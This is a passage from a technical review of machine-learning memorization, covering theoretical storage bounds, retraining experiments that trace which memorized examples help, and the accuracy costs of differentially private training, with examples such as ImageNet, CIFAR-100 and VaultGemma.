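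*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* gives bounds for any number of examples. The paper defines *excess memorization* as

$$I(\text{model};\text{data})\;-\;I(\text{model};\theta)$$

where I is mutual information and θ is the true description of the group, such as its centre. A model that contained the true centre and nothing else would have no excess memorization, because all its information about the data would be information about θ.

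The proof starts from the fact that a model needs only between two and three bits of information about a new member of a group to tell it from background examples with 10 per cent error. The model can get these bits only from the training examples. If those examples correlate only weakly with the new member, most of the information the model holds about them doesn't help predict it. A *strong data processing inequality* limits the model's information about the new member to at most a fraction ρ of its information about the training data. If ρ is 1/10,000, a model with two useful bits must hold at least 20,000 bits about the training data.

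Some of those bits may describe the group's centre, which is legitimate knowledge. A similar inequality limits that part to a fraction τ. The result is

$$\text{excess memorization}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\times(\text{information needed to predict})$$

apart from small correction terms. It applies to every learning algorithm, however the model represents what it has learned.

In the simplest application, a group is a Gaussian cluster, a cloud of points spread around a centre in d dimensions, and the background is a similar cloud around the origin. Two members of the group have a correlation of λ² in each coordinate. The paper sets λ² to a constant times 1/√d, which is about as weak as it can be if one example is to suffice for accurate classification. For n examples the factor works out as

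$$\frac{1-\tau}{\rho}\;=\;\frac{1-\lambda^2}{\lambda^4\,n}\;\approx\;\frac{d}{n}$$

with constants ignored in the last step. The n appears because averaging the examples cancels some of their noise. The average is a better guide to the next member, so fewer stored bits go to waste.

A simple learner comes close to this limit. It averages the n examples and keeps only roughly the first d/n coordinates of the average. This works for n up to a small multiple of √d. The lower bound also holds for larger n, but the paper gives no learner that matches it there.

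If each coordinate is instead a yes-or-no value, the rate is again about d/n up to around √d examples, after which almost no excess memorization is needed. A majority vote at each position recovers the true centre, so the model can contain the centre and nothing specific to the sample. With d = 10,000, that takes two or three thousand examples.

For the sparse patterns, the storage required falls much faster, as d/2²ⁿ. Each new example halves the number of noise positions that still agree by chance, which roughly doubles the share of agreeing positions that belong to the pattern. The number of positions needed to pick out a signal is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each new example cuts the storage to a quarter.

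The table uses d = 10,000 and omits constants and logarithmic factors. Both problems start at 10,000 bits, and each figure covers all of a group's examples together.

| Examples in the group | Gaussian cluster | Sparse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 156 |
| 100 | 100 | outside the theorem's range |

The sparse-pattern theorem holds only for n up to a small multiple of log d. Here log d is about 9, so the theorem doesn't apply at n = 100. The Gaussian figure for 100 examples works out to one bit per example, compared with 10,000 bits for a single example on its own. It is at the edge of the range in which a matching learner exists.

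The number of dimensions affects the Gaussian formula only through λ. A model must store so much because members of a group barely resemble one another coordinate by coordinate. At λ² = 0.01 the factor for one example is 9,900, but at λ² = 0.1 it is 90. A learner whose features make members of a group look more alike therefore needs to store far less. The paper argues that language models place similar contexts close together in their internal representations, so rare kinds of text form small clusters. That makes clusters a reasonable model, but it doesn't show how strongly the members of a real cluster correlate.

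For data with many groups, the paper adds up the requirements for each group. In the Gaussian case, a group with ℓ examples contributes about d/ℓ bits. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common groups and 92,000 training examples. Almost no group is a singleton, so the earlier theorem's bound is close to zero. The new bound is still about 10,000 × d/9 bits, roughly a ninth of what 10,000 singletons would need. The amount that must be memorized therefore falls gradually as groups gain examples, and does not drop to zero once every group has two.

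This sum depends on how well the algorithm actually performs on groups of each size, and its formula doesn't use the faulty coefficients from Feldman's theorem. The separate claim that an algorithm with near-optimal overall accuracy must perform well on groups of every size does use them.

### Storage without rare groups

A model may have to retain its training examples even when the data has no long tail. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) studies problems in which a learner chooses a list of d numbers to minimize an average loss. The loss is convex, so the learner cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The paper's hard case has no groups and no labels. Each example is a list of d values of equal magnitude, some positive and some negative, and the learner has to find the direction that best matches the average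 of the source.

In their measure, each training example is paired with a decoy, a fresh draw from the same source, and a coin flip decides which of the two goes into the training set. The measure is how much information about the coin flips can be recovered from the model by someone who has both candidates in each pair. One example can contribute at most one bit, however long it is, so the measure counts examples rather than the details stored about each.

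To come within ε of the lowest possible loss, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. Attias and colleagues prove that for any such learner there is a source of data on which the model reveals on the order of 1/ε² of the coin flips. On that data, a learner that uses no more examples than necessary must therefore leave a constant fraction of them identifiable. They also describe an efficient attacker that identifies these examples and rarely mistakes a decoy for a training example. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the identifiable examples are some fraction of 400. If the loss also curves upwards everywhere by a minimum amount, the number of examples needed and the number of coin flips revealed both fall to the order of 1/ε, or about 20.

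The result requires a dimension at least on the order of n² log n for n examples, which is about a million when n is 400. The learner isn't given the true average, so its solution has to be skewed towards the examples it has. In that many dimensions, each training example leaves a trace in the solution that a fresh example would not.

Here too, more data reduces the share of examples that must be identifiable from the model. A learner with 40,000 examples can train on 400 of them and ignore the rest, so at most 1 per cent are identifiable.

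A single direction works for every example in this problem, so a learner doesn't need to learn it case by case. An efficient learner still has to retain traces of individual examples. An attacker's ability to tell which examples a model trained on is therefore only weak evidence that the model needed a separate example for each kind of case.

### Rare parts in new combinations

The proofs about clusters treat each group as unrelated to the others, but the linear model in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* assumes that rare cases share parts. Each label is a weighted sum of the features present, and the learner has to find the weights.

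The theorem requires features to appear independently of one another, with the i-th most common appearing at a rate proportional to 1/i^α. α must be above 1 if the labels are exact and above 2 if they contain noise. The theorem also assumes that there are many more possible features than training examples, and that the learner picks the list of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data best.

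Under these conditions, most examples contain either no rare feature or just one. The examples with none determine the weights of the common features. In an example with one, the rare feature's weight is then the only unknown, so a single appearance can be enough to learn it. For instance, if the common features add up to 3 and the label is 3.7, the rare feature must contribute 0.7.

If two rare features only ever appear together, the data determine the sum of their weights but not each weight separately. With exact labels, the theorem therefore guarantees recovery of most, but not all, of the rare features seen in training. With noisy labels, each rare feature in a new combination adds an error of roughly the noise variance divided by the number of times that feature appeared, up to a logarithmic factor, so extra examples help here too.

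The condition on α excludes the Zipf distribution (α = 1), so the guarantee does not cover the distribution Feldman used to argue that the tail matters. In simulations with 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, errors rose at α = 1, both on ordinary test data and on new combinations. At that value, rare features are common enough as a group to appear in the same examples, which makes them harder to separate.

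In the paper's image-sum experiments, test loss depended heavily on architecture. On sums where two of the characters had appeared only once in training, the networks that processed each image separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18, whether they combined the results by addition, a linear layer, or a small two-layer network. The single-picture network had a loss of 23, although it fitted the training data almost perfectly. If these are squared errors, as in the linear model, that is worse than the loss of about 16 a network would get by reading the ordinary digit correctly and guessing the average value for both characters.

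Regularization raised the losses of the separate-image networks to between 0.6 and 2.9, but it affects much besides memorization, so some of the increase may have other causes. The contrast between architectures is clearer evidence, but the successful networks had the division into parts built in. The experiments therefore show that a network can reuse memorized parts when it represents them separately, but not that training would find the right parts in data where they aren't marked.

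When groups share parts, each part also has more examples, which lowers the storage bounds. Suppose 2,500 groups each combine one of 50 subjects with one of 50 settings, and the training set has two examples of each group. At d = 10,000, a learner that treats the groups as unrelated needs about 5,000 bits per group, or 12.5 million in all. A learner that represents subjects and settings separately has 100 parts with 100 examples each. It needs about 100 bits per part, or 10,000 in all, and could also handle combinations missing from the training set.

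No theorem covers this mixture of the two models, so the figures are only a rough guide. The saving also disappears for any combination whose label does not follow from its parts, like the scathing film review made of words of praise. Such a combination still needs its own example.

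## Retraining experiments that trace which memorized examples help

According to the theory, fitting rare examples helps when nothing else in the data predicts their labels. The direct way to test whether real photographs and sentences are like that is to remove an example from the training set, retrain, and see which predictions change.

### Thousands of models instead of millions

Retraining without each example in turn would take far too much computation. Training is partly random, so one retrained model is weak evidence. Estimating a single example's memorization score with a standard error of about 0.1 would require training on the order of 100 models without that example. For 50,000 examples, that makes five million training runs.

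Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by leaving out many examples at once, so that every model gives information about every example:

1. Pick a random 70 per cent of the training set and train a model on it.
2. Repeat with a new random subset each time, 2,000 times for ImageNet and 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.
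3. For each training example, sort the models into those that had it in their subset and those that did not.
4. Work out how often each group of models labels that example correctly. The difference is its estimated memorization score.
5. With the same two groups, work out how often the models label a given test image correctly. The difference is the *influence* of the training example on that test image.

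In symbols, the estimated influence of training example i on test image j is

$$\Pr_k[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i\in I_k]\;-\;\Pr_k[h_k(x'_j)=y'_j \mid i\notin I_k]$$

where I_k is the k-th random subset and h_k the model trained on it. The memorization score is an example's influence on itself.

On CIFAR-100, each example is in about 2,800 of the subsets and missing from about 1,200, which keeps the standard error below 0.02. Each run took about four hours on a single GPU, so the 4,000 runs took roughly 16,000 GPU-hours.

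The estimate differs slightly from Feldman's original score because it measures the effect of adding an example to 70 per cent of the data. Suppose the heron photograph has one near-duplicate in the training set and nothing else predicts its label. Removing only the heron photograph changes nothing, so its original score is zero. But 30 per cent of the random subsets also lack the near-duplicate, so the estimated score is about 0.3. With two near-duplicates it would be about 0.09. Feldman and Zhang mostly count an example as memorized if it scores at least 0.25, so their count includes some pairs as well as singletons. The estimate is also less open to Becker and colleagues' objection that near-duplicates score low even if a network stores both.

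### What removing memorized images costs

Feldman and Zhang used ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, for both ImageNet and CIFAR-100. About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training images scored at least 0.3, and 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those near one were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled, as the theory predicts.

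Removing the memorized 32 per cent of ImageNet images and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when an equally large random set was removed.

This comparison supports the theory only weakly. The random set contained about a third of the memorized images, yet removing it lowered accuracy three quarters as much as removing all of them. If only memorized images mattered, and all mattered equally, removing the random set would have lowered accuracy by about 1.1 points. So the other images must matter too, probably because random removal can take several members of a small group at once. But the memorized set includes mislabeled images that probably do harm, so the 3.4-point drop may understate how much the correctly labeled ones help.

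Removing an example also differs from training on it without memorizing its label. A network may learn useful features from a photograph even if it never fits the label, and removing the photograph loses those features too. Training methods that suppress memorization test more directly whether memorization helps.

Another complication is that how easily a training example can be identified depends on what else is in the data. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) studied membership inference, an attack that uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training set. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000, the attack identified 1.5 per cent of the training images. Ignoring the 5,000 most exposed images, without retraining, lowered this to 0.1 per cent. But when Carlini and colleagues removed those images and retrained, the attack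 identified 0.6 per cent of the remaining images, because some that had been safe were now exposed.

Measurement noise, the smaller training set, duplicates and limited capacity did not explain the effect. Carlini and colleagues suggest that ordinary examples become outliers once the more extreme ones are removed. A photograph's memorization score therefore depends on the other examples in the training set, and adding up the scores does not predict what happens when many examples are removed at once.

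### Which training image helps which test image

Influence bears more directly on the question about uncaught lies, because it measures how much one training case changes the outcome of another. If rare groups need their own examples, there should be many test images that a network gets right mainly because of one memorized training image.

Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images with the same label, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

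| Data set | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Chance does not explain these pairs, since an influence of 0.15 is at least six standard errors above zero on both photograph collections. When Feldman and Zhang ran the CIFAR-100 search twice, with 2,000 newly trained models each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 per cent of each set appeared in the other. MNIST has few pairs because digits vary little and each digit has thousands of examples.

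If any one of three training images is enough for the model to classify a test image correctly, each has an influence of only about 0.09, so the search misses them. The table therefore counts test images that depend on one or two training images but leaves out those that depend on a handful.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Averaged over 100 training runs, test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. So the removed images had improved accuracy almost entirely on the test images they were paired with.

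This is the best evidence in the study, and it fits the theory's claim that a memorized example helps its own small group. It also shows that real photographs are far from the theory's extreme case, in which only the memorized example predicts the label. With 100 classes, a network trained without that example would have to guess and would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Without the influential images, the network still got 45 per cent of the affected images right, even though Feldman and Zhang had selected those images because they depended on single examples.

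Feldman and Zhang picked these training images because they helped these particular test images, so the 2.54-point figure overstates how much the same images would help on new photographs. Other memorized images would help with those photographs instead. A group that makes up 1/50,000 of the data has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing among 10,000 test images, so most useful memorized images have no matching image in this test set. The 8.9 per cent share is therefore a reasonable guide to new data from the same source.

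### Near-duplicates and the size of the effect

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. These pairs reflect how people assembled the data sets more than how varied the world is. CIFAR-100 has many such duplicates between its training and test images, and Becker and colleagues found that suppressing memorization did less harm when new photographs replaced the duplicated test images.

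But more than 80 per cent of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of these showed similar but separate scenes. Duplicates therefore inflate the effect but don't fully explain it. They probably account for a larger share of the lost accuracy than of the pairs, because they have the strongest influence.

The effect is small on ImageNet, where the affected images are 2.9 per cent of the test set and most depend only partly on their training partner. If the 80 per cent figure holds for ImageNet, adding up the influences gives a loss of between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. This rough calculation suggests that at most half of the 3.4 points lost by removing all the memorized images came from strong one-to-one links.

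### Where in the network memorization happens

Feldman and Zhang tested whether they could get the same scores faster by retraining only a network's last layer. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and recorded the output of its second-to-last layer for each image. They then trained 4,000 linear classifiers on these outputs, each with a random 70 per cent of the images. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 training images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

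The earlier layers had already placed the memorized images close to others of their class, so the last layer didn't need to memorize them, although it had enough parameters to do so (more than 200,000). The linear classifiers reached 75.8 per cent test accuracy, almost the same as the full network's 75.9 per cent, while complete networks trained on 70 per cent of the images reached only 72.3 per cent.

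The 38 is not evidence that good features make memorization unnecessary, because the network that produced the features had trained on every image and label, including those later withheld from the linear classifiers. Withholding an image from the last layer therefore did not remove its effect on the model. The self-supervised systems that Bansal and colleagues studied differ because they learn their features from photographs without labels.

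Memorization can be concentrated at different depths in different networks. When Becker and colleagues tried to recover their random tags from different layers, recovery rose with depth in an ImageNet network. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model they trained to classify questions and answers by topic, it peaked at the seventh layer and then fell. Dankers and Titov, in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, describe a similar conflict in the literature. Studies of image models mostly place memorization in the deeper layers, while studies of language models suggest that this pattern does not carry over to them. The CIFAR-100 result is discouraging for anyone hoping to correct a model by changing only its last layer, but it covers one network and one data set.

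### Tests on language

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) tested the theory on three language tasks with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic.

The most memorized reviews were atypical. In the tenth of negative reviews with the highest memorization scores, about 36 per cent of the phrases were positive, compared with 23 per cent in all negative reviews and 15 per cent in the lowest-scoring tenth. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the top 30 per cent lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30 per cent.

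The test set has 1,821 reviews, so that difference is about 13 reviews, averaged over five training runs. The scores are also less reliable than Feldman and Zhang's, because Zheng and Jiang used influence functions instead of retraining. Influence functions estimate from a single trained model how its predictions would change if one example counted slightly less. Usynin and colleagues note that these estimates correlate poorly with the results of leaving examples out of deep networks, and they recommend retraining where it is practical. Zheng and Jiang also checked their method on photographs and found that removing the top-scoring images hurt performance more than removing random ones, which shows that the method finds useful examples but not that it measures memorization.

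Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) replicated this result in machine translation by actually retraining models. In *Memorisation Cartography*, they scored a million sentence pairs for memorization in each of five language pairs, using 40 models trained on random halves of the data. Scores from two sets of 20 models correlated at 0.94. Sentences with rare words scored higher, and high-scoring examples mattered most for translation quality, as the theory predicts. The paper's caveats mainly concern the models' tendency to hallucinate.

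Some results fit the theory less well. Translations that had little to do with the source sentence mostly scored low, because the models failed to fit them even after 100 passes through the data. Feldman's argument assumes that a learner cannot tell useful unusual examples from useless ones, but here ordinary training partly separated them, because the models were slow to learn the worst noise.

The closest language counterpart to the influence pairs comes from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and measured how accurately the models predicted the next token (a word or part of a word). Text in unusual formats, such as tables, all capitals or several languages, had the highest memorization scores, followed by reports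 of specific events.

Most new documents depended on no single training document. The strongest influence among the paper's printed examples, 0.378, was between two copies of the same article at slightly different web addresses. Two reports that shared long passages about the same ice hockey game had an influence of 0.067. Training documents with memorization scores above 0.4 had noticeably less influence on any new document, perhaps because many were low-quality text.

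This is much weaker support than the photographs give. The strong links came from wording that appeared in both sets, so they don't show that one example of a rare kind of document helps with another. The models had only about 112 million parameters, far fewer than current models have. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would show influence between documents that share meaning but no wording. If so, single examples would matter more widely than these experiments suggest, though their influence might also extend well beyond one small group.

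### What changes in larger networks

Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, applied the same estimator to networks of different sizes, with 400 random subsets for each. On CIFAR-100, the average memorization score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly. The larger networks already classified their training images with about 100 per cent accuracy, so better accuracy on unseen images could only lower the score. On ImageNet, the networks never fitted the whole training set, and the average kept rising with size.

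The average hides the fact that in larger networks, more images scored near zero and more scored near one. If changes of less than 0.05 count as no change, about 46 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images had scores that fell as networks grew, either throughout or after an initial rise, and 17.5 per cent had scores that kept rising. With a tolerance of 0.1, the shares are 29 and 30 per cent, so the relative size of the two groups depends on the cut-off. Images with falling scores tended to be hard but correctly labeled, while those with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabeled.

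Distillation, in which a small network learns from a large one's outputs instead of the recorded labels, similarly reduced memorization while raising test accuracy. In one comparison, 97 per cent of the images whose memorization scores fell came from the group whose scores otherwise rose with network size. Much of what the small network stopped memorizing was therefore probably not worth memorizing.

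Lukasik and colleagues also tested substitutes that take less compute than the score, such as how early in training a network learns an example. These correlate well with the score but don't reproduce its split between high and low values, so results that rely on them may not hold for the score itself. The choice of threshold seems to matter less. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) calls the usual threshold of 0.25 "rather arbitrary", but its main trends also held at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

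Models trained without class labels need a different memorization score, and larger ones seem to memorize somewhat more. *Captured by Captions* (2025) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The average memorization score was 0.457 for a larger model and 0.438 for a smaller one. The gap was much larger between mis-captioned images, which averaged 0.586, and the others, which averaged 0.440. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) also found that networks with more parameters could memorize more.

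None of these experiments can show that every learner must memorize. Retraining shows whether a particular algorithm needed an example, given the rest of its data, but another algorithm might have predicted the same label without it. Feldman and Zhang compared four architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorized largely the same images, with more differences between architectures whose accuracy differed more. This overlap could reflect something about the photographs, or just that all four networks were similar and trained in similar ways. The lower memorization scores in larger networks favour the second explanation for many images, because the photographs stayed the same and a better learner could label them correctly from the others.

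## Experiments that block memorization and measure what is lost

Other experiments keep every example but train in a way that makes memorizing difficult. If rare groups depend on memorization, they should lose the most accuracy.

### How unequal the loss should be

Feldman calculated the expected loss for a learner whose memorization scores cannot exceed 0.5. The problem has ten equally likely labels, and every example is labeled correctly. Group frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and knowing one group's label doesn't help predict another's.

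| Training examples | Groups | Lowest possible error | Error added by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

In the first row, the singletons' groups account for about 3.7 per cent of new data, and a learner with this limit gets at least 40 per cent of that wrong. In the second row, the singletons' groups make up 8.8 per cent. (The error in Feldman's proof does not affect these figures, because the labels are all correct and equally likely.)

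Suppose a hospital trains one model on two unrelated populations of patients, with 50,000 records from one and 10,000 from the other, as in the first two rows. The limit raises the smaller population's error by more than twice as many percentage points. A population can also lose this much accuracy because it is more varied, as in the third row. In relative terms, the larger population's error rises more, by about 80 per cent (from 1.8 to 3.3 per cent), compared with about 30 per cent for the smaller one. So the prediction that rare cases suffer most is about the increase in percentage points.

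### A penalty for telling photographs apart

Becker and colleagues also used their random tags to suppress memorization. They penalized the rest of the network when the extra layer recovered a photograph's tag. The penalty is −λ log(1 − p), where p is the probability the layer gives to the correct tag and λ sets the strength. (The paper omits the minus sign, but without it the penalty would reward the network for making tags easy to recover.) With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.1 when p is 0.1 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so the network can reduce the penalty most by obscuring the photographs that the layer identifies confidently.

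On ImageNet, the best setting raised a vision transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent, while its training accuracy fell. With ten extra layers, each trained on a different set of tags, test accuracy reached 69.2 per cent. The gain disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the tags on every pass through the data, which made the tags impossible to learn. The gain therefore came from suppressing details of individual photographs, not from a side effect of the penalty.

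On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the difference from ImageNet comes from the data. Becker and colleagues suspected that the number of examples was the cause, so they trained on random subsets of ImageNet. The penalty helped only when they kept a large fraction of the photographs. Their explanation is that in a small sample, the features that a class's photographs share may be accidental, and a network that can't use the details of single photographs has to rely on those shared features.

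They also tried ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training photographs. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 examples. Results for larger classes improved in some cases but not in others.

The theory predicts this pattern, but the effect is much larger than the theory implies. A class with 60 photographs is far from a singleton, and Feldman's argument doesn't imply that a model must be able to memorize single labels to learn it. The penalty was also ten times as strong as the best setting on full ImageNet, so it probably suppressed features that a few dozen photographs share, as well as those specific to one.

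On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged. This widened the generalization gap, so the average memorization score must have risen. The network stored less detail about each photograph but memorized more labels in Feldman's sense. The drop in test accuracy is therefore not evidence that blocking label memorization lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, by contrast, the gap narrowed, so the network memorized fewer labels, and it became more accurate.

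It is also unclear how much memorization the penalty removed. Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of the transformer's twelve layers. Tags became harder to recover from layers 10 to 12 but easier from layers 2 to 6. The network's ability to classify photographs also moved to earlier layers. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network converted details of single photographs into class information earlier, where the penalty could not detect it.

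Other variations suggest that the gain in accuracy doesn't track the amount of memorization removed. A penalty on layer 8 alone improved test accuracy by a similar amount, although the tags could be recovered again soon after that layer. A penalty on all twelve layers hid the tags from every layer's output but did not improve accuracy. A membership inference attack was right 64.3 per cent of the time without the penalty and 62.3 per cent with it, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. In the language model RoBERTa, the penalty reduced memorization in every layer but did not improve accuracy.

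### How differential privacy limits memorization

Differential privacy limits memorization by definition, wherever in the network it might happen. Take two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta$$

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means a stricter guarantee.

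The same inequality applies to a model's answer on a single photograph. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and nothing else in the data predicts the right one. A model trained without the photograph is right 10 per cent of the time, so a private model trained with it can be right at most e^ε × 10 per cent of the time. At ε = 1.8 that limit is 60 per cent, which has the same effect as capping the memorization score at 0.5. At ε = 2.3 it reaches 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer usefully limits accuracy on singletons. Two examples from the same group double the effective ε, so the limit weakens quickly as groups grow.

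The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, changes each training step. An ordinary step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, where an example's gradient is the change in the network's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on it. The private version works as follows:

1. Compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
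3. Add the gradients together, add random noise, and update the weights.

### The early finding of unequal losses

The best-known early evidence comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They cut the training examples of the digit 8 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary network correctly classified 97 per cent of new 8s and 99 per cent of 2s, which had kept all their training examples. A network trained with differential privacy (ε = 6.2) correctly classified 77 per cent of the 8s and 98 per cent of the 2s.

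Both steps of the method put a small group at a disadvantage. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s was about 12 units long, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so shortening the gradients reduces the 8s' influence on training more. A batch of 256 also contains only two or three 8s, too few to average out the noise. Shortening the gradients without adding noise reduced accuracy on the 8s only to 93 per cent, so the large drop also depended on the noise.

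The 20 points lost on the 8s are explained by the training method rather than the definition, because the guarantee places no practical limit on what a model can learn from 500 examples together. Feldman cites this result as confirmation of his theory, and others often read it the same way, but it concerns a group of 500 examples rather than a singleton.

Group size isn't the only factor in how much accuracy a group loses under differentially private training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a private model on photographs of plants and animals, and it still classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in the training data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which an underrepresented class lost 68 points of accuracy while the well-represented classes lost 7. But on two data sets of personal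 records in the same paper, the minority group did not always lose more than the majority.

More recent theory does connect the method to memorization. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) analyses the shortening and the noise separately and concludes that private training suppresses memorization of class-specific features, which hurts performance on long-tailed data most. Its experiments match this prediction.

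### How pretraining narrows the gap

A network that already has good features needs to learn less from the private data. *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features* (2022) found that accuracy under private training kept improving as the pretrained model and its pretraining dataset grew, which closed much of the gap with non-private training.

The strongest figures come from Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. They pretrained a network on four billion web images without differential privacy, then trained it on ImageNet with differential privacy. It reached 88.5 per cent accuracy at ε = 8, only 1.4 points below the same network trained on ImageNet without privacy, and 86.8 per cent at ε = 1.

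The result at ε = 8 does not test Feldman's theory, because at that setting the model's chance of getting an unpredictable label right can still rise from 0.1 per cent, a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, to certainty. The result at ε = 1 is more informative, because the model could then get a singleton with an unpredictable label right at most 0.27 per cent of the time, and even a group of five examples at most about 15 per cent. Yet accuracy was only about 3 points lower than without privacy. So with these features, probably no more than a few per cent of test photographs depended on labels memorized from a handful of ImageNet examples.

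However, the guarantee covers only the ImageNet training, not the earlier pretraining on four billion images. Those images probably include many examples of groups that are rare in ImageNet, and the network could memorize them. Pretraining may therefore have moved some of the memorization to an earlier stage instead of making it unnecessary.

Berrada and colleagues' medical results are better evidence that shared features can replace memorization. The team pretrained a network on 14 million ordinary photographs and then trained it privately on chest X-rays, which look very different. On a set of 224,000 X-rays, the chance that the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one was 89.2 per cent with privacy (ε = 8) and 90.0 per cent without. On a second set, differences in performance between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger in the private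 model.

That is an important correction to the 2019 finding, but it covers only demographic groups. A model could still do badly on rare diseases or odd camera angles within every group. Results for very small groups also varied more, in both directions.

Pretrained features help only if they suit the new task. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a simple network and finds that the loss after private training grows as the useful features in the pretraining data and the private data diverge. If they differ enough, pretraining is worse than starting from scratch.

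### A language model trained privately from the start

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, so it had no earlier non-private stage in which to memorize. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a fact appears in only one sequence, and the model would otherwise give the right answer 1 per cent of the time, training on that sequence can raise this to at most 7.4 per cent.

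The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. The last column below shows VaultGemma's advantage over random guessing as a share of Gemma 3's.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Guessing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | 33% | 80% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 25% | 58% |
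| Finishing a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 25% | 39% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | about 0% | 28% |

Performance dropped most on trivia, as one would expect if facts need memorizing more than general skills do, but it dropped nearly as much on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Blocked memorization probably explains only part of the trivia loss, because private training made the whole model weaker and the models also differ in training data and methods.

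Gemma 2 2B is a closer comparison because it was trained on the same data as VaultGemma, although it has about twice as many parameters. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent and Gemma 2 scored 50.3 per cent. GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, before those articles existed, scored 39.1 per cent.

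Ramesh and colleagues also tested new knowledge separately from old. They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data. Beforehand, 32.9 per cent of the model's claims about recent AI topics were correct. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7 per cent, but private training at ε = 16 raised it only to 33.8 per cent. Private training made no significant difference to scores on topics from the original data. These scores came from an automatic checker whose agreement with human raters was only fair to moderate. However, the raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

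In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below even 60 were not enough. Large models would probably need fewer appearances, because private training relies on large batches to average out the noise it adds, and this training set had only 580 statements per pass. VaultGemma's batches, by comparison, held about 518,000 sequences.

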